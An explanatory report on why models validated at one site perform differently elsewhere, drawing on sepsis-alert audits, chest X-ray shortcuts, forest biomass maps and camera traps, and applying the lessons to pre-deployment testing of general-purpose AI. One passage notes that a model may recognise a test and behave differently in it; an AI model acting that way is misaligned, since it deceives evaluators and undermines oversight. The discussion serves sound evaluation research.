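# What multi-site validation failures imply for pre-deployment evaluation of general-purpose AI

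## Validation, sites and the testing of general-purpose models

External validation means testing a finished predictive model on data from a place or time not used in building it. It matters because a model that scores well where it was developed often scores differently elsewhere. Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns of sepsis or reads chest X-rays, and ecologists have had it with programs that identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. A site is a place or organisation with its own people, equipment and habits, such as a hospital, region or camera location.

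General-purpose AI means models that serve many tasks their developers did not list in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are the main example. In pre-deployment evaluation, a developer tests such a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap" between results in these tests and performance in the real world. Multi-site validation studies record what happens to a model's test scores when it moves to a new site, though testing a hospital risk score is very different from testing a chatbot.

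### Split data and new sites

The developer of a predictive model usually starts with past cases that have known outcomes, such as X-rays with their diagnoses, and divides them at random into training, validation and test sets. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded outcomes in the training set. The developer then uses the validation set to choose between versions of the model ("validation" has a different meaning in medicine) and the test set only at the end, to score the chosen version. The sets are kept separate to guard against memorising. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a model can score perfectly on its training cases by storing every answer, and then have to guess on new ones.

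A test score is an estimate whose typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. By the textbook's approximation, about 10,000 cases are enough to estimate a model's true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that nobody has used the test set to guide development. If a developer changes the model in response to a test result, the next score on the same cases is less trustworthy.

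This precision concerns only the population that supplied the data. Adding more cases from the same hospital makes such an in-distribution score more precise, but does not make it informative about any other hospital. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to the common habit of calling the two parts of a random split independent, since both come from the same source. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) add that a random split can preserve the same artefact in both parts.

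In a case from the textbook, a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting differences in age, hormones or diet. If the data were split at random, the test set would contain the same two groups, and the model's score would look excellent. Those differences would be of little use in a clinic where the healthy and the sick are both older men.

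### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its development data, through a random split or repeated resampling of the same records. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that its purpose is to check reproducibility and catch overfitting, which occurs when a model fits accidents of its training data. Suppose a hospital builds a model on 8,000 records and tests it on 2,000 others from the same archive. If the model classifies 1,800 of them correctly, its accuracy in internal validation is 90%.

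External validation checks whether a model performs as well at a new site. Suppose a hospital in another city runs the same model, unchanged, on 2,000 of its own records. If the model classifies 1,620 correctly, its external accuracy is 81%. Further testing on the first archive, however extensive, might not have revealed the drop.

Developers with data from several sites can also use an intermediate design, internal-external cross-validation. They leave out one site, build the model on the rest, test it on the omitted site, and repeat this for every site. Collins and colleagues prefer this to permanently setting some sites aside, because the final model can use all the data while the developer still sees how much performance varies. They also think a model may not need an immediate external test if its development data are large and representative of the people it will serve, but representativeness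 is the harder condition to meet.

Even a good external result may not hold in other places or at later times. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patient populations differ between places, so do measurements (scanners, laboratory kits, the habits of individual doctors), and both change over time. In their view, a single external study shows performance in one setting at one time, which is not enough to call a model "validated".

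### AUROC and calibration

Percentage correct is a crude measure for a model that produces probabilities. Medical studies more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risks of 80% and 40%, and two healthy patients risks of 50% and 10%. It ranks the sick patient higher in three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

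Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model predicts a 20% risk of illness for each of 100 patients and 20 of them fall ill, it is well calibrated for that group. If only 10 fall ill, the predicted risk was twice the observed rate.

A model can have a good AUROC but poor calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but doctors who followed the new estimates would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk. Calibration can also worsen over time while the AUROC holds up. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, kept an AUROC between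 0.79 and 0.85 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the mortality it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, which cites this case, concludes that calibration is usually the more fragile of the two when a model is used in a new place or at a later time.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's development or test data and the cases it is used on. Statisticians distinguish three basic kinds of shift, according to what changes in the relation between a case *x* (such as an image or a set of symptoms) and its outcome or label *y*.

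In covariate shift, the cases change but the probability of each outcome given the case, *P(y | x)*, stays the same. A program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs faces this shift when it has to sort cartoons of them.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, *P(y)*, changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, so *P(x | y)* stays fixed. For example, flu causes the same cough and fever in July and January, but a far larger share of people with those symptoms have flu in January.

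In concept shift, the correct answer for the same case changes. The textbook's example is the word "coke", which means one brand in some parts of the United States and can mean any fizzy drink in others.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the same three kinds and adds a fourth for any shift that fits none of them. Many shifts between real sites probably belong in the fourth, since a new hospital can have different patients, a different disease rate and a different scanner all at once.

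The kinds of shift affect scores differently. Pure label shift disrupts calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends on how the model ranks positive cases against negative ones, not on how common either is. Covariate shift can lower the AUROC even if the model has learned the right relation, because patients who resemble one another more closely are harder to rank. Concept shift can damage both calibration and the AUROC, and it may be undetectable from the cases alone, since the correct labels can change while the cases stay the same.

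These kinds of shift also differ in how far a developer can correct them. A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training case by its probability at the new site divided by its probability at the old one. Estimating the weights takes only unlabelled cases from the new site. But weighting cannot add a kind of case that the training data lack altogether, such as cartoons when all the training images are photographs.

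Sometimes using a model causes the shift. The textbook gives the example of a lender that learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in trainers. Once the lender acts on this, all its applicants wear Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

### What developers test before release

Four types of test dominate the evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

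Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or software faults to repair, with a standard scoring method. They help show whether a new model improves on its predecessor and which model suits a given job, but they stop being useful for these comparisons when many models score near the top. Grey and Segerie (2025) also warn, in a review of safety evaluation methods titled *Safety by Measurement*, that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do or to predict how it will behave in deployment.

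Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that could contribute to serious harm, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Developers use the results in what they call if-then commitments, under which a company applies stated safeguards or holds a model back if it reaches a stated level of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On that basis it released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Anthropic had made a stricter decision in April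 2026, when a large rise in capability led it to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers check whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth under pressure and stays within its permissions. The results inform further training and the choice of scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and software through which a model runs. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but handled them better with the safety instructions that Anthropic's chat service adds. The score therefore depended on both the model and its scaffold, and another company building on the same model may use different instructions.

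In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. Its findings are mainly evidence about whether the safeguards are strong enough for launch. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have and how many rounds of attack they make, and failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

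### From a test score to conduct in use

Each of these decisions relies on a test score to predict how the model will behave in real use. The prediction can be wrong because of sampling error, which a larger test can reduce. It can also be wrong because the test cases differ from the cases in real use (distribution shift), or because the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

The inference also runs together two questions. One is whether the average will hold across all use. The other is whether performance will hold in a given deployment context, the counterpart of a site for a general-purpose model: a recognisable combination of users, task, tools and surroundings. (Where one context ends and the next begins is much less obvious than it is for hospitals.)

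Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of test cases, which are divided evenly among ten contexts. It may succeed 95% of the time in every context, or 99% of the time in nine and 59% in the tenth. Now suppose the second case is true, and after release the tenth context makes up half of all use, with the rest spread over the other nine. The average falls to 79%, although the model performs as it did in the test in every context. The average can therefore change because the mix of uses changed, even when performance within each context did not. And if the average stays at 95%, the model may still be failing 41% of the time in one context.

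The question an evaluation needs to answer depends on the decision it informs. A developer that wants to know how many harmful answers to expect per million conversations needs an absolute rate, averaged across contexts. A test that only ranks two models correctly will not provide that rate, much as a good AUROC does not guarantee calibration. A clinic or a bank needs the figure for its own context. Declaring a model safe to release on the basis of dangerous-capability tests requires a stronger assumption, that the model cannot do much more than it did in the test in any context, with any user and any scaffold.

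In a post on simulating deployment, OpenAI notes that traditional evaluations lean towards contexts where a problem has already occurred, which makes them a poor guide to how often it will occur across all use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried a model built for very long tasks, the company saw failures outside the scope of its tests. It paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI argues in the same piece that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the range and length of the tasks in real deployment.

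That is sound advice for estimating an average, but it helps much less with a single context. A test of 10,000 cases that mirrored real use exactly would include only about ten from a context that accounts for one use in a thousand, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10% with any confidence.

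## The same clinical model scored at many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis. One of the most common programs, made by the American electronic health records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it, so researchers have been able to evaluate the same product at many sites.

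### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to a summary by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model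 Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Part of the gap probably arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise, so the team used its own definition of sepsis and its onset. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong". Dutta and colleagues list other tests of the first version, which also gave very different results under different rules. One that relied on diagnosis codes gave an AUROC of 0.83. Another gave 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

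The first version's performance also varied among nine networked hospitals. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, Michigan Medicine reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One team scored all nine hospitals, so a change of definition probably doesn't explain those differences.

### Version 2 at four health systems

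In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a large set of decision trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each one switched it on. All four systems had tuned the model before then.

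For a fair comparison, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site (a sensitivity of 60%). They then measured specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
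| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among scored encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The four AUROCs average 0.87, slightly above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites in its own validation, so version 2 performed as promised on average. But even after local tuning, the four AUROCs differ by up to 0.10, compared with 0.03 in Epic's validation. The positive predictive value at Oregon was twice that at Michigan.

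Version 2 still scored higher than the first version at every site, and its AUROC varied about half as much across sites. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong and colleagues ran it silently on the same patients. No site ran version 2 untuned, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from the tuning.

The thresholds are the more serious problem for anyone who wants to set up the model once and use it everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. If all four health systems adopted it, Michigan, which already misses 40% of its cases at 14, would miss more. The other three would catch more than 60%, because 25 is below their thresholds in the table, but they would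 also have more false alarms than the table implies. A shared threshold of 14 would bring Michigan back to 60% and add still more false alarms elsewhere. At 37, only Emory would catch 60%. The published figures show the direction of these changes but not their size, and some of the difference in thresholds may come from the tuning, which can stretch or shrink the scale of the scores.

Setting a separate threshold for each hospital equalises the share of cases caught, but not the workload from false alarms. The figures in the table imply about 160 false alarms per 1,000 scored encounters at Michigan and about 40 at MetroHealth. Similarly, if harmful requests to a chatbot scored lower in some deployment contexts than in others, a safety filter with a single cut-off would catch a smaller share of them in those contexts.

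A hospital could easily miss this problem by testing at a single site. Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 it caught 62% of sepsis cases. A reader could not tell from these figures that the same threshold would catch far fewer cases elsewhere.

The 60% in the table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

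The choice of scoring rule can affect the result as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently through 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The same scores had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis, a range nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 when researchers used one peak score per hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they checked throughout each stay whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The four-system study used one definition and one scoring method throughout, so something else must explain the spread in its results.

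### Heart disease, dialysis and schizophrenia

The sepsis audits follow one product, whereas a review cited by Van Calster and colleagues covers 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external validation. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients, and similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the external median to 0.68, so the similarity among patients accounted for about a third of the 0.12 drop. The rest must have other causes, such as overfitting or differences in measurement.

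Developers often try to anticipate such losses using only their own data. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how far short this can fall in *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*. They studied 328 dialysis patients at four centres in Guangdong, China, and built a model to identify those whose use of medicines differed from their prescriptions. The model used where patients lived, their income and their beliefs about medicines. It had an AUROC of 0.723 on the data used to build it.

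The researchers first corrected this figure by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from the same 328 patients, with repeats allowed, and refitted the model to each one. Comparing the refitted models' scores on their own samples with their scores on the original data estimates how much of the AUROC is due to overfitting. The corrected AUROC was 0.701. The researchers then used internal-external cross-validation, leaving out one whole centre at a time. The AUROC fell to 0.601 for all the predictions together, and ranged from 0.462 to 0.789 at the individual centres. The bootstrap did not reveal this drop because its samples mixed patients from all four centres, so it could detect overfitting to chance patterns among the patients but not dependence on the centres.

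The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Only 72 of the patients were taking their medicines as prescribed, so the figures for single centres are imprecise. The four centres' AUROCs also average 0.66, above the pooled 0.601. Pooling ranks patients from different centres against one another, which lowers the AUROC if predictions are too high at one centre and too low at another, even if the ranking within each centre is sound. Some of the drop therefore probably came from poor calibration.

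Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, found a more complete failure under unusually favourable conditions. They used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 usable patients in total. Every patient had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and every trial measured symptoms on the same scale. The models used 217 facts known at the start of treatment to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

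The models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.72 on the patients used to build them. In cross-validation, which tests a model on patients from the same trial who were left out of the fitting, the average was 0.60. In the other trials it was 0.54, and only three of the 20 pairings of training and test trials beat chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54, so more varied training data did not help.

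Most of the fall from 0.72 happened before the models were tested outside their own trial. In cross-validation within that trial, they kept just under half of their apparent advantage over guessing (0.10 out of 0.22), so they had little real signal to lose between sites. Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure: the patients differed too much between trials, the trials had not collected the right data, or outcomes depend too much on the setting. Their results are not enough to tell which of these is correct.

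### Patient mix and measurement

A more uniform mix of patients can also lower the AUROC within a single group of hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues used the same software and definition of sepsis throughout, and found that the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients have anything from sprains to organ failure, whereas almost everyone in intensive care is very ill. Patient mix probably helps to explain the results of the four-system study too. Michigan and Oregon, which had the lowest AUROCs, contributed only large referral hospitals, and more of their sepsis cases began after admission, when the condition is harder to predict.

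A model's AUROC can be higher at hospitals with sicker patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of tumours were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. Every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres. Developers therefore cannot assume that performance will fall at one type of hospital and hold at another.

Two hospitals with identical patients may still record them differently. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that some had asked about it more thoroughly. A model that uses this answer therefore receives different information depending on who asked the question. More careful measurement may not fix this, because a model fitted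 to rough measurements can perform worse on precise ones.

The outcomes may be just as uncertain as the inputs. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. If one hospital's radiologists mention pneumonia more readily than another's, a model's score can change between the two even if its predictions are equally good at both.

### Local practice

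Medical records partly reflect what staff already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture or start antibiotics, and a model with access to those orders can predict sepsis by detecting the doctor's suspicion. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues suggest may have contributed to its poor performance. A model that relies on such orders can score well without giving doctors new information, and it may fail at a hospital where doctors order the same tests for different reasons.

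Version 2 seems to rely on this much less. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUROC fell by about 0.02 at each site. But Dutta and colleagues found mixed results. The AUROC did not fall when they stopped counting at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics under the definition used to train the model, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactic acid, another test for sepsis.

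Local practice also affects which patients count as cases. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, making the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch to version 2. All four sites had also been using alerts from the first version, so the switch probably changed doctors' behaviour only slightly.

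### Shortcuts that identify the hospital

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its development data but isn't reliably connected to the condition itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.717 on NIH images. One trained at the NIH had an AUROC of 0.750 there and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither model's AUROC fell significantly on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

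The researchers then trained a model on both NIH and Mount Sinai images. On a test set from the same two sources it reached an AUROC of 0.931, the best internal result in the study, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set. In Indiana, where knowing the hospital was no help, the model scored 0.815.

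X-rays contain information about where they were taken. Another model identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished emergency department images from ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital.

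To test whether models use such clues, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two sources. When both sources had the same rate, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on internal test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Choosing between these models by internal score would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse in Indiana. Because the researchers changed only one factor, this is stronger evidence about causes than an ordinary audit provides.

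Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts without using a second hospital's data. Their model detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. They then built new test sets, matching patients with and without fractures on more and more variables. Matching by age and sex hardly changed the AUROC (0.76). Adding other patient details, such as a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The model had apparently learned to predict fractures almost entirely from patient characteristics and hospital processes, rather than from the fracture itself.

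When Badgeley and colleagues applied this test to a hip-fracture model from another research group, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match in that dataset, so they may have missed some shortcuts, but an AUROC that high suggests the model was detecting fractures.

### What the audits leave open

An audit can show that a score differs between hospitals, and with enough patients it can measure the difference very precisely, but explaining the difference is harder. The four health systems in the study of version 2 differed in their patients, in where sepsis began, in how quickly they ran blood counts and in how they had tuned the model, and four results are too few to separate that many causes. Zech and colleagues had the same trouble with their original comparison because Mount Sinai had more seriously ill patients than Indiana, but its labels also counted pneumonia that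 a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many hospitals tested the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on an X-ray. A model that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung could score well at every hospital that uses this treatment and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing the model only on patients who have not yet been treated might expose the problem.

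Published audits are also a selective sample. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require external validation, researchers have a reason to report one favourable setting and leave out the others. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, far above most of the independent results for Epic's first version. Many of the studies developed and tested their models on past records, and several used the same public databases, so they did not represent 34 separate groups of patients. Where a study reported several models, the review could use the best one. Even so, its range for a comparable model in a new setting is 0.660 to 0.983.

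The AUROCs in these studies don't show how far a language model's score would fall in a new deployment context, but the methods for finding shortcuts apply more directly. Suppose a developer tests a safety filter on harmful requests from one collection and harmless requests from another. The filter could score well on a random split by recognising the collection, much as a model could score well on the combined X-ray test by recognising the hospital. The developer could check for this before release by balancing the sources, or by matching the requests for length, language and format. However, matching only works for recorded features. Hospitals routinely log the scanner and the department, while a collection of prompts may come with no record of who wrote them or why.

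## Satellite maps and camera traps tested on held-out places

The hospitals in the sepsis and X-ray studies differed in many ways at once, which made the results hard to explain. But mapmakers know how far apart their sites are, so they can withhold places at a chosen distance from the training data and measure how accuracy changes as that distance grows.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two patches of forest a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, rainfall and trees. Statisticians call this similarity spatial autocorrelation, and it undermines a random split between training and test data. Field surveys tend to cover a few areas densely, so almost every patch in a random test set has close neighbours in the training set. A model can then score well by predicting roughly the same value for each test patch as for its neighbours, even if it has learned nothing that would help elsewhere.

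In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on maps of forest biomass. Scientists use biomass, here the weight of living trees above ground, to estimate how much carbon a forest stores. Two standard maps of tropical forest carbon had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, which led the researchers to suspect the validation method.

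They started with more than 190,000 inventory plots in five central African countries, where surveyors had measured 11.8 million trees, and combined the plots into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the biomass of each square. It used nine variables from satellite images and 27 describing the environment, such as climate and terrain.

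For the random split, the researchers divided the squares into ten groups by chance and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. The predictions accounted for 53% of the variation in biomass between squares (*R²* = 0.53), with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%. A reader would reasonably conclude that models can predict forest biomass fairly well from satellite and climate data.

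For the spatial split, they sorted the same squares into 44 geographic clusters and predicted each cluster with a model trained on the others. *R²* fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Even with 36 variables, the model was barely better than always guessing the average of the training data, which gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

A third test measured how accuracy depended on distance from the training data. The researchers picked 1,000 test squares and, for each one, removed every training square within a given radius. With nothing removed, the *R²* was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and was close to zero beyond 100 km. This fits the forest data, in which the biomass of two squares is correlated up to about 120 km apart.

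The model seems to have used its 36 variables mainly as a proxy for a square's location. A second model that received only the geographic coordinates did about as well at every radius. The researchers also found that the variables could predict a square's position to within about 25 km. The problem is similar to that of an X-ray model that relies on signs of which hospital an image came from. A routine check would have missed the problem, because the model's errors showed no spatial pattern after the random split.

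Other maps show similar gaps. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil nematodes (microscopic worms) whose *R²* was 0.46 when the data were split at random and 0.19 when they were split by location. For a global map of leaf area relative to leaf weight, the figures were 0.62 and 0.30.

### Cameras in new locations

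A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or movement. It photographs the same background each time, so a model can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona compared image recognition at familiar and new places, using camera-trap photographs from 20 locations. They kept ten randomly chosen locations out of training and used nine of them in the final test. At the other ten, they set aside the photographs from odd-numbered days to test recognition at familiar locations. They alternated days because splitting the photographs at a single date would have mixed the effect of place with seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife. The final test had 15,827 images from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones.

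*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on recognising British wildlife, reports that models were substantially less accurate at new locations than at familiar ones, largely because they had relied on the image backgrounds. It also reports a later example from Canada's national parks, where researchers trained six image-recognition networks on 47,279 photographs. The best network was 95.6% accurate at the training locations and 68.7% accurate at unseen ones, so its error rate was about seven times higher in new places.

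The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) made this kind of test standard for machine-learning researchers. Its iWildCam section tests models on images from cameras left out of training. Lighting, colours, angle, background, vegetation and the frequency of each species all vary from camera to camera.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a model in Gabon that was 90% accurate on 23,868 images from 227 camera stations kept out of training, even though its training data lacked some of the species. A model trained in the United States was 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species. These studies differ in their animals, cameras and training data, so they cannot show why one model generalised better to new places than another.

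Repeated photographs from the same cameras also make a test seem more precise than it is. Ten thousand images from 20 cameras provide much less evidence about new locations than ten thousand from 2,000 cameras. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tested models on African wildlife, accounts for this by resampling whole camera sites, or whole bursts of images where the sites are unknown, to calculate margins of error. Developers could do the same for a chatbot test whose cases come in batches from a few users or prompt templates.

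### The area of applicability

A test on held-out places gives one average score, but some new places resemble the training data much more than others. The nematode map covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although its makers had no samples from either region. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose showing predictions only within an "area of applicability", where the training data support the model and its cross-validation score should hold on average.

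To find this area, a mapmaker first puts all the predictors on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mapmaker then multiplies each predictor by its importance in the model, so that a difference in a variable the model hardly uses counts for little. The next step is to measure the distance *d*<sub>k</sub> from a new location *k* to the most similar training point. This is a distance between predictor values, not a distance on the ground. Dividing it by the average distance between all pairs of training points, *d̄*, gives the dissimilarity index:

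*DI*<sub>k</sub> = *d*<sub>k</sub> / *d̄*

An index of 0 means that the new location has the same predictor values as a training point. In an example from Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29, or 1.07. The new location therefore differs more from the nearest training point than training points differ from each other on average.

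To set the cut-off, the mapmaker calculates the same index for every training point, measuring to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold (one of the groups withheld in turn). The cut-off is the largest of these values after outliers are removed. An outlier is any value that exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.2 and 0.4, any value above 0.7 would be an outlier, so the cut-off could be at most 0.7 and a location with an index of 1.07 would fall outside the area.

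The preprint reports a test of the method, with a slightly different cut-off, on 972 simulated maps whose true values were known everywhere. The prediction error closely matched the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and was considerably higher outside it. A random forest's own uncertainty measure can miss this increase in error, because the range of its trees' predictions doesn't necessarily widen as conditions move beyond the training data.

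The method also shows that, when data are clustered, a random split gives a lower error than a spatial split but a smaller area of applicability. Every test point in the random split has a very similar training point, so the error estimate applies to less of the map.

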